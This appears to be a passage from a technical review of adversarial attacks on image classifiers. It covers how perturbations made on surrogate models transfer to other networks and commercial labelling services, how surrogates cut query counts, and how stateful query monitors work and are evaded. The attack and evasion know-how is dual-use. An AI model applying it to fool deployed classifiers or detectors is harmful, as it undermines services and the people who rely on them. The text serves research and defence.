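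Some papers give only the target's error rate on the original images, $e_0$, and on the altered ones, $e_1$. These limit the share $r$ of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors:

$$\frac{e_1 - e_0}{1 - e_0} \le r \le \frac{e_1}{1 - e_0}.$$

In the example, $r$ must lie between 32.5% and 57.5%. The true value equals the lower limit because the attack did not correct any of the target's original mistakes.

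When researchers use several surrogates, they can report either the average transfer rate or the share of original images for which at least one surrogate works. If each of three surrogates yields images that fool the target on a different 20 of the 100 originals, the average rate is 20%, but at least one surrogate works for 60% of the originals.

### Untargeted and targeted transfer in 2016

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* tested transfer between three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Untargeted attacks made on one network caused another to misclassify 61–95% of the images. When the researchers targeted a specific wrong class for each image, the second network returned that class at most 4% of the time.

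This gap arises partly because no network returned more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes anywhere in the plane where the networks' boundaries lined up so well. An attack confined to that plane could not reach most classes. All three ResNets first changed their answer to "orange" as the image moved along VGG-16's gradient, but the networks disagreed about the label further from the photograph.

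Attacking four networks at once raised the success rate of targeted attacks on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. The rate was highest when the fifth network was a ResNet, probably because the four then included two other ResNets. Untargeted attacks on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time.

The researchers also submitted altered images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and architecture they did not know. Some images were altered using VGG-16 so that a model would assign them a chosen class. Clarifai gave these images labels unrelated to the true class 57% of the time, and labels close to the chosen class 2% of the time. For images made using four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labelled one altered photograph of a pug, for which the chosen class was "sea lion", as "sea seal" and "ocean". Clarifai did not use ImageNet's labels, so the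 researchers had to judge which answers were close.

### More than 100 attacks under one protocol

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than 100 attacks on the same 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They divided the attacks into six families, according to whether they change how gradients accumulate, transform the image, use a different loss, train a network to generate perturbations, modify the surrogate, or combine several surrogates.

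Most of the attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate. The targets were five defended systems and seven other undefended networks, four of which were vision transformers. Wang and colleagues counted every misclassified image, including those the target would have got wrong without an attack. Their averages also include ResNet-50, so the table adds averages without it.

| Untargeted attack | Published average | Average without ResNet-50 | Rate on the transformer ViT |
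|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients at nearby points | 52.7% | 48.8% | 31.9% |
| MEF, which looks for flat maxima | 77.5% | 75.7% | 68.4% |
| OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations | 91.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% |

Iterated FGSM fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images but transferred less well than a single FGSM step, evidently because it had overfitted to the surrogate. The gap between the two attacks widens from 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points when ResNet-50 is left out.

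Testing published methods under one protocol also changed their ranking. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM came out after VMI-FGSM but had average success rates of only 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues blame comparisons that leave out strong earlier attacks. They also note that many recent methods compute gradients on several copies of each image, and ask researchers to report how much computation their methods use. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better method or from more computation.

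Some of their advice conflicts with their own results. They recommend adjusting the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble, or regularising the gradients, instead of averaging the surrogates equally. Of the four methods they cite for this, only one beat equal averaging, by 67.1% to 66.8%. Adding surrogates made a much larger difference. On the nine targets outside the ensemble, going from one surrogate to four raised the momentum attack's average from 27.7% to 52.2%.

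### Current defences and targeted attacks

The next table gives rates from the same benchmark against the five defences. L2T is an attack that learns which image transformations to combine.

| Defence | Momentum, untargeted | OPS, untargeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 60.9% | 0.2% |
| Random smoothing | 27.4% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Denoising network (HGD) | 17.9% | 98.1% | 86.8% |
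| Purifying network (NRP) | 58.5% | 92.5% | 2.7% |
| Purification with a diffusion model (DiffPure) | 13.3% | 88.9% | 2.9% |

Most of the adversarially trained network's errors under the momentum attack are probably ordinary mistakes that it would also make on the original images, since even iterated FGSM, which transfers poorly elsewhere, left it with an error rate of 39.7%. If the network misclassifies 39% of the original images, the momentum attack may have fooled it on as few as 2.6% of the images it first got right. OPS, a stronger attack, would have fooled it on at least 36% of them.

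L2T's targeted rate against undefended targets ranged from 41.5% on ViT to 93.6% on Visformer, both transformers. Wang and colleagues also list targeted rates of 36–70% for OPS against the five defences. These look more like untargeted error rates, because the figure for the adversarially trained network is 45.2%, more than twice the 19.7% for the undefended VGG-16.

### One surrogate or the best of 59

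A deepfake detector labels a face image as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated training images. They used each detector in turn to alter 2,000 manipulated images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested whether the other detectors labelled the altered images as real. For each detector tested, they counted only the images it had labelled as manipulated before the alteration.

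The researchers used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and CW–EOT. CW–EOT searches for a perturbation that takes the image past the boundary by a set margin and still works after small random rotations, shifts and noise. The table gives average success rates over the 60 targets.

| What counts as success | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate's version works, averaged over surrogates | 7.21% | 19.52% |
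| A version from at least one of 59 surrogates works | 91.90% | 90.01% |
| The same, without surrogates that share the target's architecture or include all its manipulated training images | 29.71% | 62.59% |

For AutoAttack, the median target accepted at least one altered version of 96.94% of the images. A low average can easily lead to such a high figure. If each of 59 versions had an independent 7.21% chance of working, at least one would work for

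$$1 - (1 - 0.0721)^{59} \approx 98.8\%$$

of the images. Real attempts are not independent, and some surrogates are much better than others, but many attempts still raise the total quickly.

The 96.94% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these 59 versions, because it assumes the attacker knows which version of each image works. An attacker who posts a single version, made on a randomly chosen surrogate, should expect to succeed 7.21% of the time. To reach the upper bound, the attacker would have to test the versions on the target, using up to 59 queries per image, or predict the results some other way. Even the strict rule in the last row lets the attacker choose the best of 30 or 40 surrogates after seeing the results.

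Adversarial examples transfer more often when the attacker knows something about the target, even without querying it. Under AutoAttack, transfer rates averaged 21–32% for surrogates with the target's architecture. Given the overall average, the other surrogates must have averaged only about 3–5%. Mamede and colleagues also compared pairs matched on the other measured characteristics.

| Shared characteristic | Increase under AutoAttack | Increase under CW–EOT |
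|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |

The best surrogate therefore depends on the attack as well as the target. An attacker using CW–EOT gains more from matching the target's pretraining than from matching its architecture.

Many of the detectors were weak outside the kind of manipulation they were trained on. On a mixture of manipulations, they scored a random manipulated image higher than a random real one 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Images with scores close to the detector's threshold may change label after almost any alteration, which would raise the rates for "at least one" success. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between training runs.

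### Classifiers with hand-designed features

Older image classifiers often use a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides an image into small cells and records the strength and direction of the edges in each. This coarse summary might discard adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attacking a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and passing the altered images to four classical classifiers that used HOG.

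The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on their training images with their cross-validation accuracy, which is measured on images left out of training. The perturbation budget is 4/255.

| Classifier | Unaltered, left out of training | Unaltered training images | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
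| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |

For the first three classifiers, FGSM reduced accuracy to about the level they reach on new, unaltered images. Much of the drop may therefore come from losing the advantage they have on images they were trained on. In the nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, every unaltered training image is its own nearest neighbour. The linear SVM had almost no such advantage, so it gives the best evidence of transfer. Its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 27.4%, so at least 34.8% of the images it first got right became errors. Hsain and colleagues are right that HOG does not stop transfer, but their largest relative drop at this budget, 59.1% for a kernel SVM, probably overstates the attack's effect on new images.

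FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 tests on classical classifiers. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details of VGG16 that HOG discards. However, FGSM also lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that takes raw pixels as input, from 90% to 77%, while PGD lowered it only to 83%. Together with Wang and colleagues' results, this suggests that PGD overfitted VGG16 regardless of the kind of features the target used.

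### Adversaries built from optimal transport

Optimal transport is the study of how to move one collection of points onto another as efficiently as possible. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design an adversary that alters a whole set of images with one learned function. The adversary is penalized in proportion to the squared distance it moves each image, instead of being held to a fixed budget. With the best such function, reassigning destinations among the images cannot reduce the total squared distance. The paper guarantees this property by making the learned function the gradient of a convex function.

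In one experiment, an adversary was trained together with a source ResNet-18, and the altered CIFAR-10 images were then given to four other ResNet-18 networks and four vision transformers. The source network misclassified 2,336 of the 9,085 altered images. Of those 2,336, the other ResNets misclassified 82–91% and the transformers 73–81%.

These figures use the $Q/P$ rule, and another rule would give different ones. The ResNet with the highest rate, 90.8%, misclassified 57.7% of all the altered images. It also misclassified 46% of those the source classified correctly, so its errors went well beyond the source's. The source's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, while the other ResNets lost 39–56 points and the transformers lost 25–40. The source had been trained against this adversary, which probably explains why its accuracy fell less than the targets' did.

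When the source and target models were both wrong, the other ResNets gave the same wrong label as the source 52–63% of the time, while the transformers did so 43–46% of the time. An untargeted rate does not show this difference, which would matter to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label.

### Tests on deployed services

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares nine attacks on four commercial image-labelling services. The table covers one of these attacks, GRA, and adds a lower bound on the share of initially correctly labelled images that the services mislabelled after the attack.

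| Service | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after attack | Error after attack | Correct images turned into errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 25.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 17.5% | 82.5% | 62.8% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 14.6% | 85.4% | 69.9% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 34.2% | 65.8% | 46.8% |

Tencent's error rate after the attack was higher than Alibaba's, but more than half of Tencent's answers were already wrong before the attack. By the lower limit, Alibaba was more vulnerable.

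Several other tests used very few images. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 76–86% on Baidu's service and 74–80% on Alibaba's, using 50 images that were initially classified correctly. On Baidu's service, the best attack beat the next best by 86% to 78%, a difference of four images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a lead of at least 5 percentage points on Baidu's service, or at least three of 60 images.

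The definition of success also varies. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports separate rates for a wrong top label and for no correct label among the top five. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) asked vision-language models for a one-word label and counted any change of label as a success, so a switch from "dog" to "puppy" would count. The attack in *DP-TRAE* (2025) also queried Baidu's service, so its 92% success rate there is not a pure transfer rate.

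Targeted attacks can also work on deployed services. In an example from *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Google Cloud Vision labelled an altered image "American lobster", the class the attack was targeting, with a confidence of 0.89. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes how images altered within a budget of 16/255 steered the results of four image-search services towards a chosen concept. These are selected examples, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

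### Which comparisons are valid

Comparisons are safest between attacks tested in one study with the same images, surrogate, targets, budget and counting rule. Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. For targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Visformer, *Everywhere Attack* reports a success rate of 32.2% for its method combined with an earlier attack called Logit, while Wang and colleagues list 72.6% for the same method. The two tests may have used different base attacks, images or model weights.

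Differences in image selection have a similar effect. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses 5,000 correctly classified images, so its rates exclude many of the ordinary mistakes that Wang and colleagues count. A reader can adjust for this only if a study reports the target's error rate on the original images. Even then, the formula usually gives a range, and two studies' ranges may overlap.

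In 2016, targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 succeeded 1% of the time, while L2T reached 80.5% in 2026. The studies used different methods, but the comparison is still informative because the earlier attack made larger changes to the image. Its root-mean-square change was about 23 levels per pixel value, while the later budget allowed at most 16. Larger perturbations therefore cannot explain the improvement, and neither can ordinary mistakes, because they rarely produce the chosen class.

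For the same pair of architectures, the untargeted rate was 79% in 2016 and 57.9% for the momentum attack in 2026. The inputs were changed more in 2016, which could explain the whole difference, so these rates do not support a similar conclusion.

Results on images are also weak evidence about text classifiers. Attacks on text usually replace words, so they have no equivalent of a limit on each pixel's change, and researchers must check that the new wording keeps its meaning. Wang and colleagues note that attacks which greedily replace the most important words often produce changes that work poorly on other models, but report no transfer rates for text.

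## Combining a surrogate with a small number of queries

An attacker can use a surrogate to find a candidate direction of attack without querying the target, but can't tell from the surrogate whether the target responds to that direction in the same way. The target's answers to queries do show this, but each reveals so little that an attacker without a surrogate needs thousands of queries. Combined attacks start with the surrogate's direction and use the target's answers to correct it.

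### What a surrogate is worth in queries

The cosine formula for averaging labels around a boundary point also puts a price on the surrogate's suggestion. Solving it for $N$ gives the number of label queries that would produce an estimate with cosine $c$ to the true normal:

$$N \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\, d\, \frac{c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

For a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 dimensions, it takes about 2,400 label queries at a point to estimate the target's gradient as accurately as a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.1 with it, and about 9,900 if the cosine is 0.2. If the target returns scores, about 1,500 queries are enough for a cosine of 0.1, because each answer gives the size of a change as well as its sign.

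*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected cosine for random directions that are all perpendicular to one another. Such directions are slightly more efficient, which lowers the two label-query counts to about 2,360 and 9,460.

A surrogate is worth far fewer label queries for small images. If the average gradient cosines that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 also hold at the boundary, an ordinary surrogate is worth about 98 label queries, and one trained with a sharpness-aware method is worth about 193.

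When an attacker combines a surrogate direction of cosine $\alpha$ with $q$ queries along perpendicular directions, and weights the two correctly, the squared cosines add:

$$\cos^2 \approx \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\frac{2q}{\pi d}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ on the large image, 100 queries raise the cosine only to 0.102, while 2,400 raise it to 0.14. A few queries therefore hardly improve a good suggestion. They are more useful for checking whether a suggestion is good and for choosing the best of several.

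### A better starting point

The simplest use of a surrogate is to run PGD on it and start the label-only search in the resulting direction. Ma and colleagues tried this against Inception-v4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. After 2,000 queries, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the original image was 12.2 with this start and 18.1 with the best of 100 random directions. After 10,000 queries, the random start gave the smaller distance, 4.0 compared with 4.5. Against a vision transformer, the surrogate start remained slightly better throughout. The surrogate start therefore helps most clearly when queries are few.

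### Biasing the random directions

A transfer-based prior is a guess about the target's gradient that comes from a surrogate. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, used one to bias the random directions of a score-based attack. Each direction is a mixture

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, r,$$

where $v$ is the surrogate's normalised gradient and $r$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The attack measures how the target's loss changes along $v$, estimates the cosine from this, and calculates the best $\lambda$.

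For the 224-by-224 image and 50 queries per estimate, the rule gives the surrogate no weight if the cosine is below 0.0026. Above 0.026, it uses only the surrogate's gradient and skips the 50 queries. This upper threshold is low because 50 score queries in random directions give a cosine of only about 0.018.

The table gives the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack on ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The last three columns show results when the random directions are restricted to smooth patterns on a 50-by-50 grid. Success rates were at least 97.7% in every test.

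| Target | No surrogate | Best $\lambda$ | Smooth, no surrogate | Smooth, $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5 | Smooth, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 1,047 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 634 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 552 | 232 |

Without the grid, the surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43–61%. The reduction was largest against ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the smooth attack needed more queries than it did without a surrogate. No fixed weight suits a whole attack, because the surrogate's gradient became less aligned with the target's as the attack went on.

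### Priors when the target returns only labels

Deciding how much weight to give a prior is harder when the model returns only labels, because one query shows whether a direction helps but not how much. Ma and colleagues first treated the surrogate's direction as one of $q$ directions, with the same weight as each random one. If the prior is perfect and $q = 200$, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, 200 random directions alone would give 0.20.

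The second method, Prior-OPT, uses bisection to measure how quickly the boundary distance changes along the prior and along the combined random directions. If the two bisections take 26 queries each, a prior on the large image needs a cosine of about 0.015 to save as many queries as the bisections use.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added momentum to this search. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances for untargeted attacks on Swin, a vision transformer. The surrogates were ResNet-50 and ConViT, also a transformer.

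| Queries | No surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and ConViT | No surrogate, 56-by-56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.9 | 29.3 | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| 4,000 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| 6,000 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Reaching an average distance of about 12.7 took 6,000 queries with no surrogate, 4,000 with one and 2,000 with two. However, searching a smaller space without a surrogate did better at every query budget than using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

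The second surrogate probably helps largely because it resembles the target. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adding ConViT to ResNet-50 roughly halved the distance on Swin after 10,000 queries, from 9.6 to 4.9. Against ResNet-101, the ResNet-50 prior alone cut the distance after 2,000 queries from 21.2 to 7.1, and adding four more surrogates reduced it only to 5.4.

Surrogates also helped against a classifier based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. After 10,000 queries, the success rate was 30.7% with no surrogate and 78.8% with both surrogates. With both, the rate was 48.7% after 2,000 queries.

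Surrogates helped much less in long targeted attacks. On Inception-v4, one surrogate reduced the average distance after 2,000 queries from 65.5 to 49.4, but after 20,000 queries the distance was 13.7 with the surrogate and 12.7 without it. Searching the smaller space without a surrogate reduced it to 7.4. Ma and colleagues point out that a direction leading to the chosen class on the target model may lead to another class on the surrogate. The surrogate's normal may then belong to a different boundary from the one the attacker wants to cross.

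Most of these tests also favour the attacker, who knows the target's classes and has surrogates trained on the same images. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found that these advantages lead researchers to overestimate how well attacks transfer (*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, 2025).

### Adjusting an ensemble by feedback

An attacker with many surrogates can use the target's answers to decide how much weight each should get. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, called their version of this idea BASES. It minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses for the chosen class,

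$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(x+\delta),$$

and submits the result. If the attack fails, BASES raises and lowers one weight, creates an altered image for each case, and keeps the one with the lower loss on the target. With 20 surrogates, the search has 20 dimensions instead of 150,528. The cost is that it can reach only perturbations that some mixture of the surrogates produces.

With perturbations limited to 16/255, targeted attacks succeeded on 95.9% of images for VGG-19, 99.4% for DenseNet-121 and 99.7% for ResNeXt-50. They took 1.8 to 3.0 queries on average. The best earlier methods needed 70 to 101 queries and succeeded less often.

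Transfer accounted for much of this success. With equal weights on the ensemble's models, the first query fooled VGG-19 for 54% of images, and feedback raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The ensemble also included models closely related to each of the three targets, such as VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19.

In the label-only version, BASES adjusts the weights against a surrogate that stands in for the target, saves every altered image, and submits the images to the target one at a time until one works. The attacker uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop. The success rate was close to 100% on five of six targets. On ViT-L/16, a transformer unlike most of the ensemble, it rose from 18% on the first query to 63%.

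Untargeted BASES attacks changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries. DPAttack averaged only 19 queries on the same service without a surrogate, so even a large ensemble may save few queries on an easy target.

### When a surrogate wastes queries

Bayesian optimisation keeps a running statistical estimate of the target's loss $f$ and uses it to choose each query. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) started that estimate from $\lambda f'$, the surrogate's loss $f'$ multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They proved an upper limit on the total shortfall from the best possible loss that is proportional to the distance between $f$ and $\lambda f'$.

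Suppose the two loss functions, treated as vectors, have length 1 and a cosine of $\rho$. With no surrogate, the distance is 1. Trusting the surrogate fully ($\lambda = 1$) gives a distance of $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, which is greater than 1 whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5, so even a positively correlated surrogate can be worse than none. The best weight is $\lambda = \rho$, which gives $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and can never make the limit worse.

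The attack fits this weight to the query results. After five rounds, the fitted weight was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. If these values approximate $\rho$, fully trusting the surrogate should help on CIFAR-10 and hurt on ImageNet, as it did. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks that use scores and at most 1,000 queries.

| Dataset and target | No surrogate | Full trust | Fitted weight |
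|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 89.2% | 60.8% | 91.4% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 77.5% | 43.9% | 83.6% |

Trusting the surrogate fully is risky. On MobileNet-v2, half of the successful attacks with full trust took at most 26 queries, compared with 54 for the fitted weight, but full trust failed on about a fifth of the images. When the surrogate is wrong about an image, the attack keeps querying in the wrong places.

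On CIFAR-10, the median was 11 queries, and the first ten were random. At least half of the successful attacks therefore needed at most one query guided by the surrogate, so they were close to pure transfer attacks.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A defender who returns only labels blocks the 2019 and 2024 attacks of Cheng and colleagues as published, along with the version of BASES that adjusts weights using the target's loss. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that rounding scores or adding noise to them also defends against score-based attacks.

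Hiding scores slows attackers who have a surrogate but does not stop them. The 2019 attack used scores and averaged 745 queries against Inception-v3 under an $\ell_2$ limit of 16.4. Under the same limit, the label-only attack of Xu and colleagues used one surrogate and reached an average distance of 14.0 against Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries. The networks and methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

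Query limits work best against attacks that need the most queries. Under Google's old rate limit, extracting a small network would take years, but 2,000 queries would take just over a minute. A limit low enough to stop an attack that needs three queries would also stop most customers. Limits on each account can still make copying a model harder. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, cite a monitor that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

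### Detecting series of similar queries

Most label-only attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and searching it for runs of similar images. *Blacklight* (2020) reduces each image to short fingerprints and compares them with those of earlier queries from all users. Hooda and colleagues report that defences of this kind have cut the success rate of some strong attacks to as low as 0%.

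A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms on harmless queries. Hooda and colleagues proved that the false-alarm rate limits the detection rate, but their general bound is loose. Reducing false alarms from 1% to zero tightens the largest allowed similarity threshold by only 1%. Their tests of two detectors, on up to a million images, are better evidence, and all of them showed the trade-off.

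The 2026 study of soft labels tested Blacklight on a stream of ImageNet photographs and stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings, Blacklight caught 91% of attack queries but also flagged 42% of harmless ones. Settings that removed the false alarms lowered detection to 54%. Camera stills made up two-sevenths of the harmless images, so a service that receives few of them should have fewer false alarms.

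The study's own detector also checks whether the scores of similar images drift over time, as they do when each query depends on earlier answers. It caught all the attacks on ImageNet, with a false alarm rate of 6%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would flag 60,000 of them.

Detection also has to happen before the attack succeeds. This detector needed an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and its second check starts only after 15 similar queries. BASES usually finished within three queries. A surrogate therefore weakens monitoring as well as saving queries, because it leaves the detector fewer queries to analyze.

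Monitors can detect attacks sooner in some settings. *MalProtect* (2023), a monitor for malware classifiers, detected attacks after two to seven queries, depending on the dataset. Attackers evaded it at most about 18% of the time, whereas they evaded three earlier monitors at least 60% of the time in most tests.

Published attacks have evaded several monitors, including Blacklight. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced attacks designed to bypass the kind of defence they proposed, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that monitors that compare queries one pair at a time remain vulnerable to newer attacks. A 0% success rate for older attacks therefore doesn't show how a monitor will perform against an attacker who knows about it.

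None of these measures stops an attack made entirely on a surrogate. Gu and colleagues note that the attacker needs no access to the target while preparing such an attack. The attacker sends the target only the finished image, so there are no scores to hide, no excess queries to refuse and no series of queries to detect.

Making the target harder to fool helps defend against both surrogate-based and query-based attacks. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the 2024 attack with a fitted weight succeeded 27–36% of the time within 1,000 queries, even with access to the target's scores and an adversarially trained surrogate. Without the surrogate, it succeeded 20–26% of the time.
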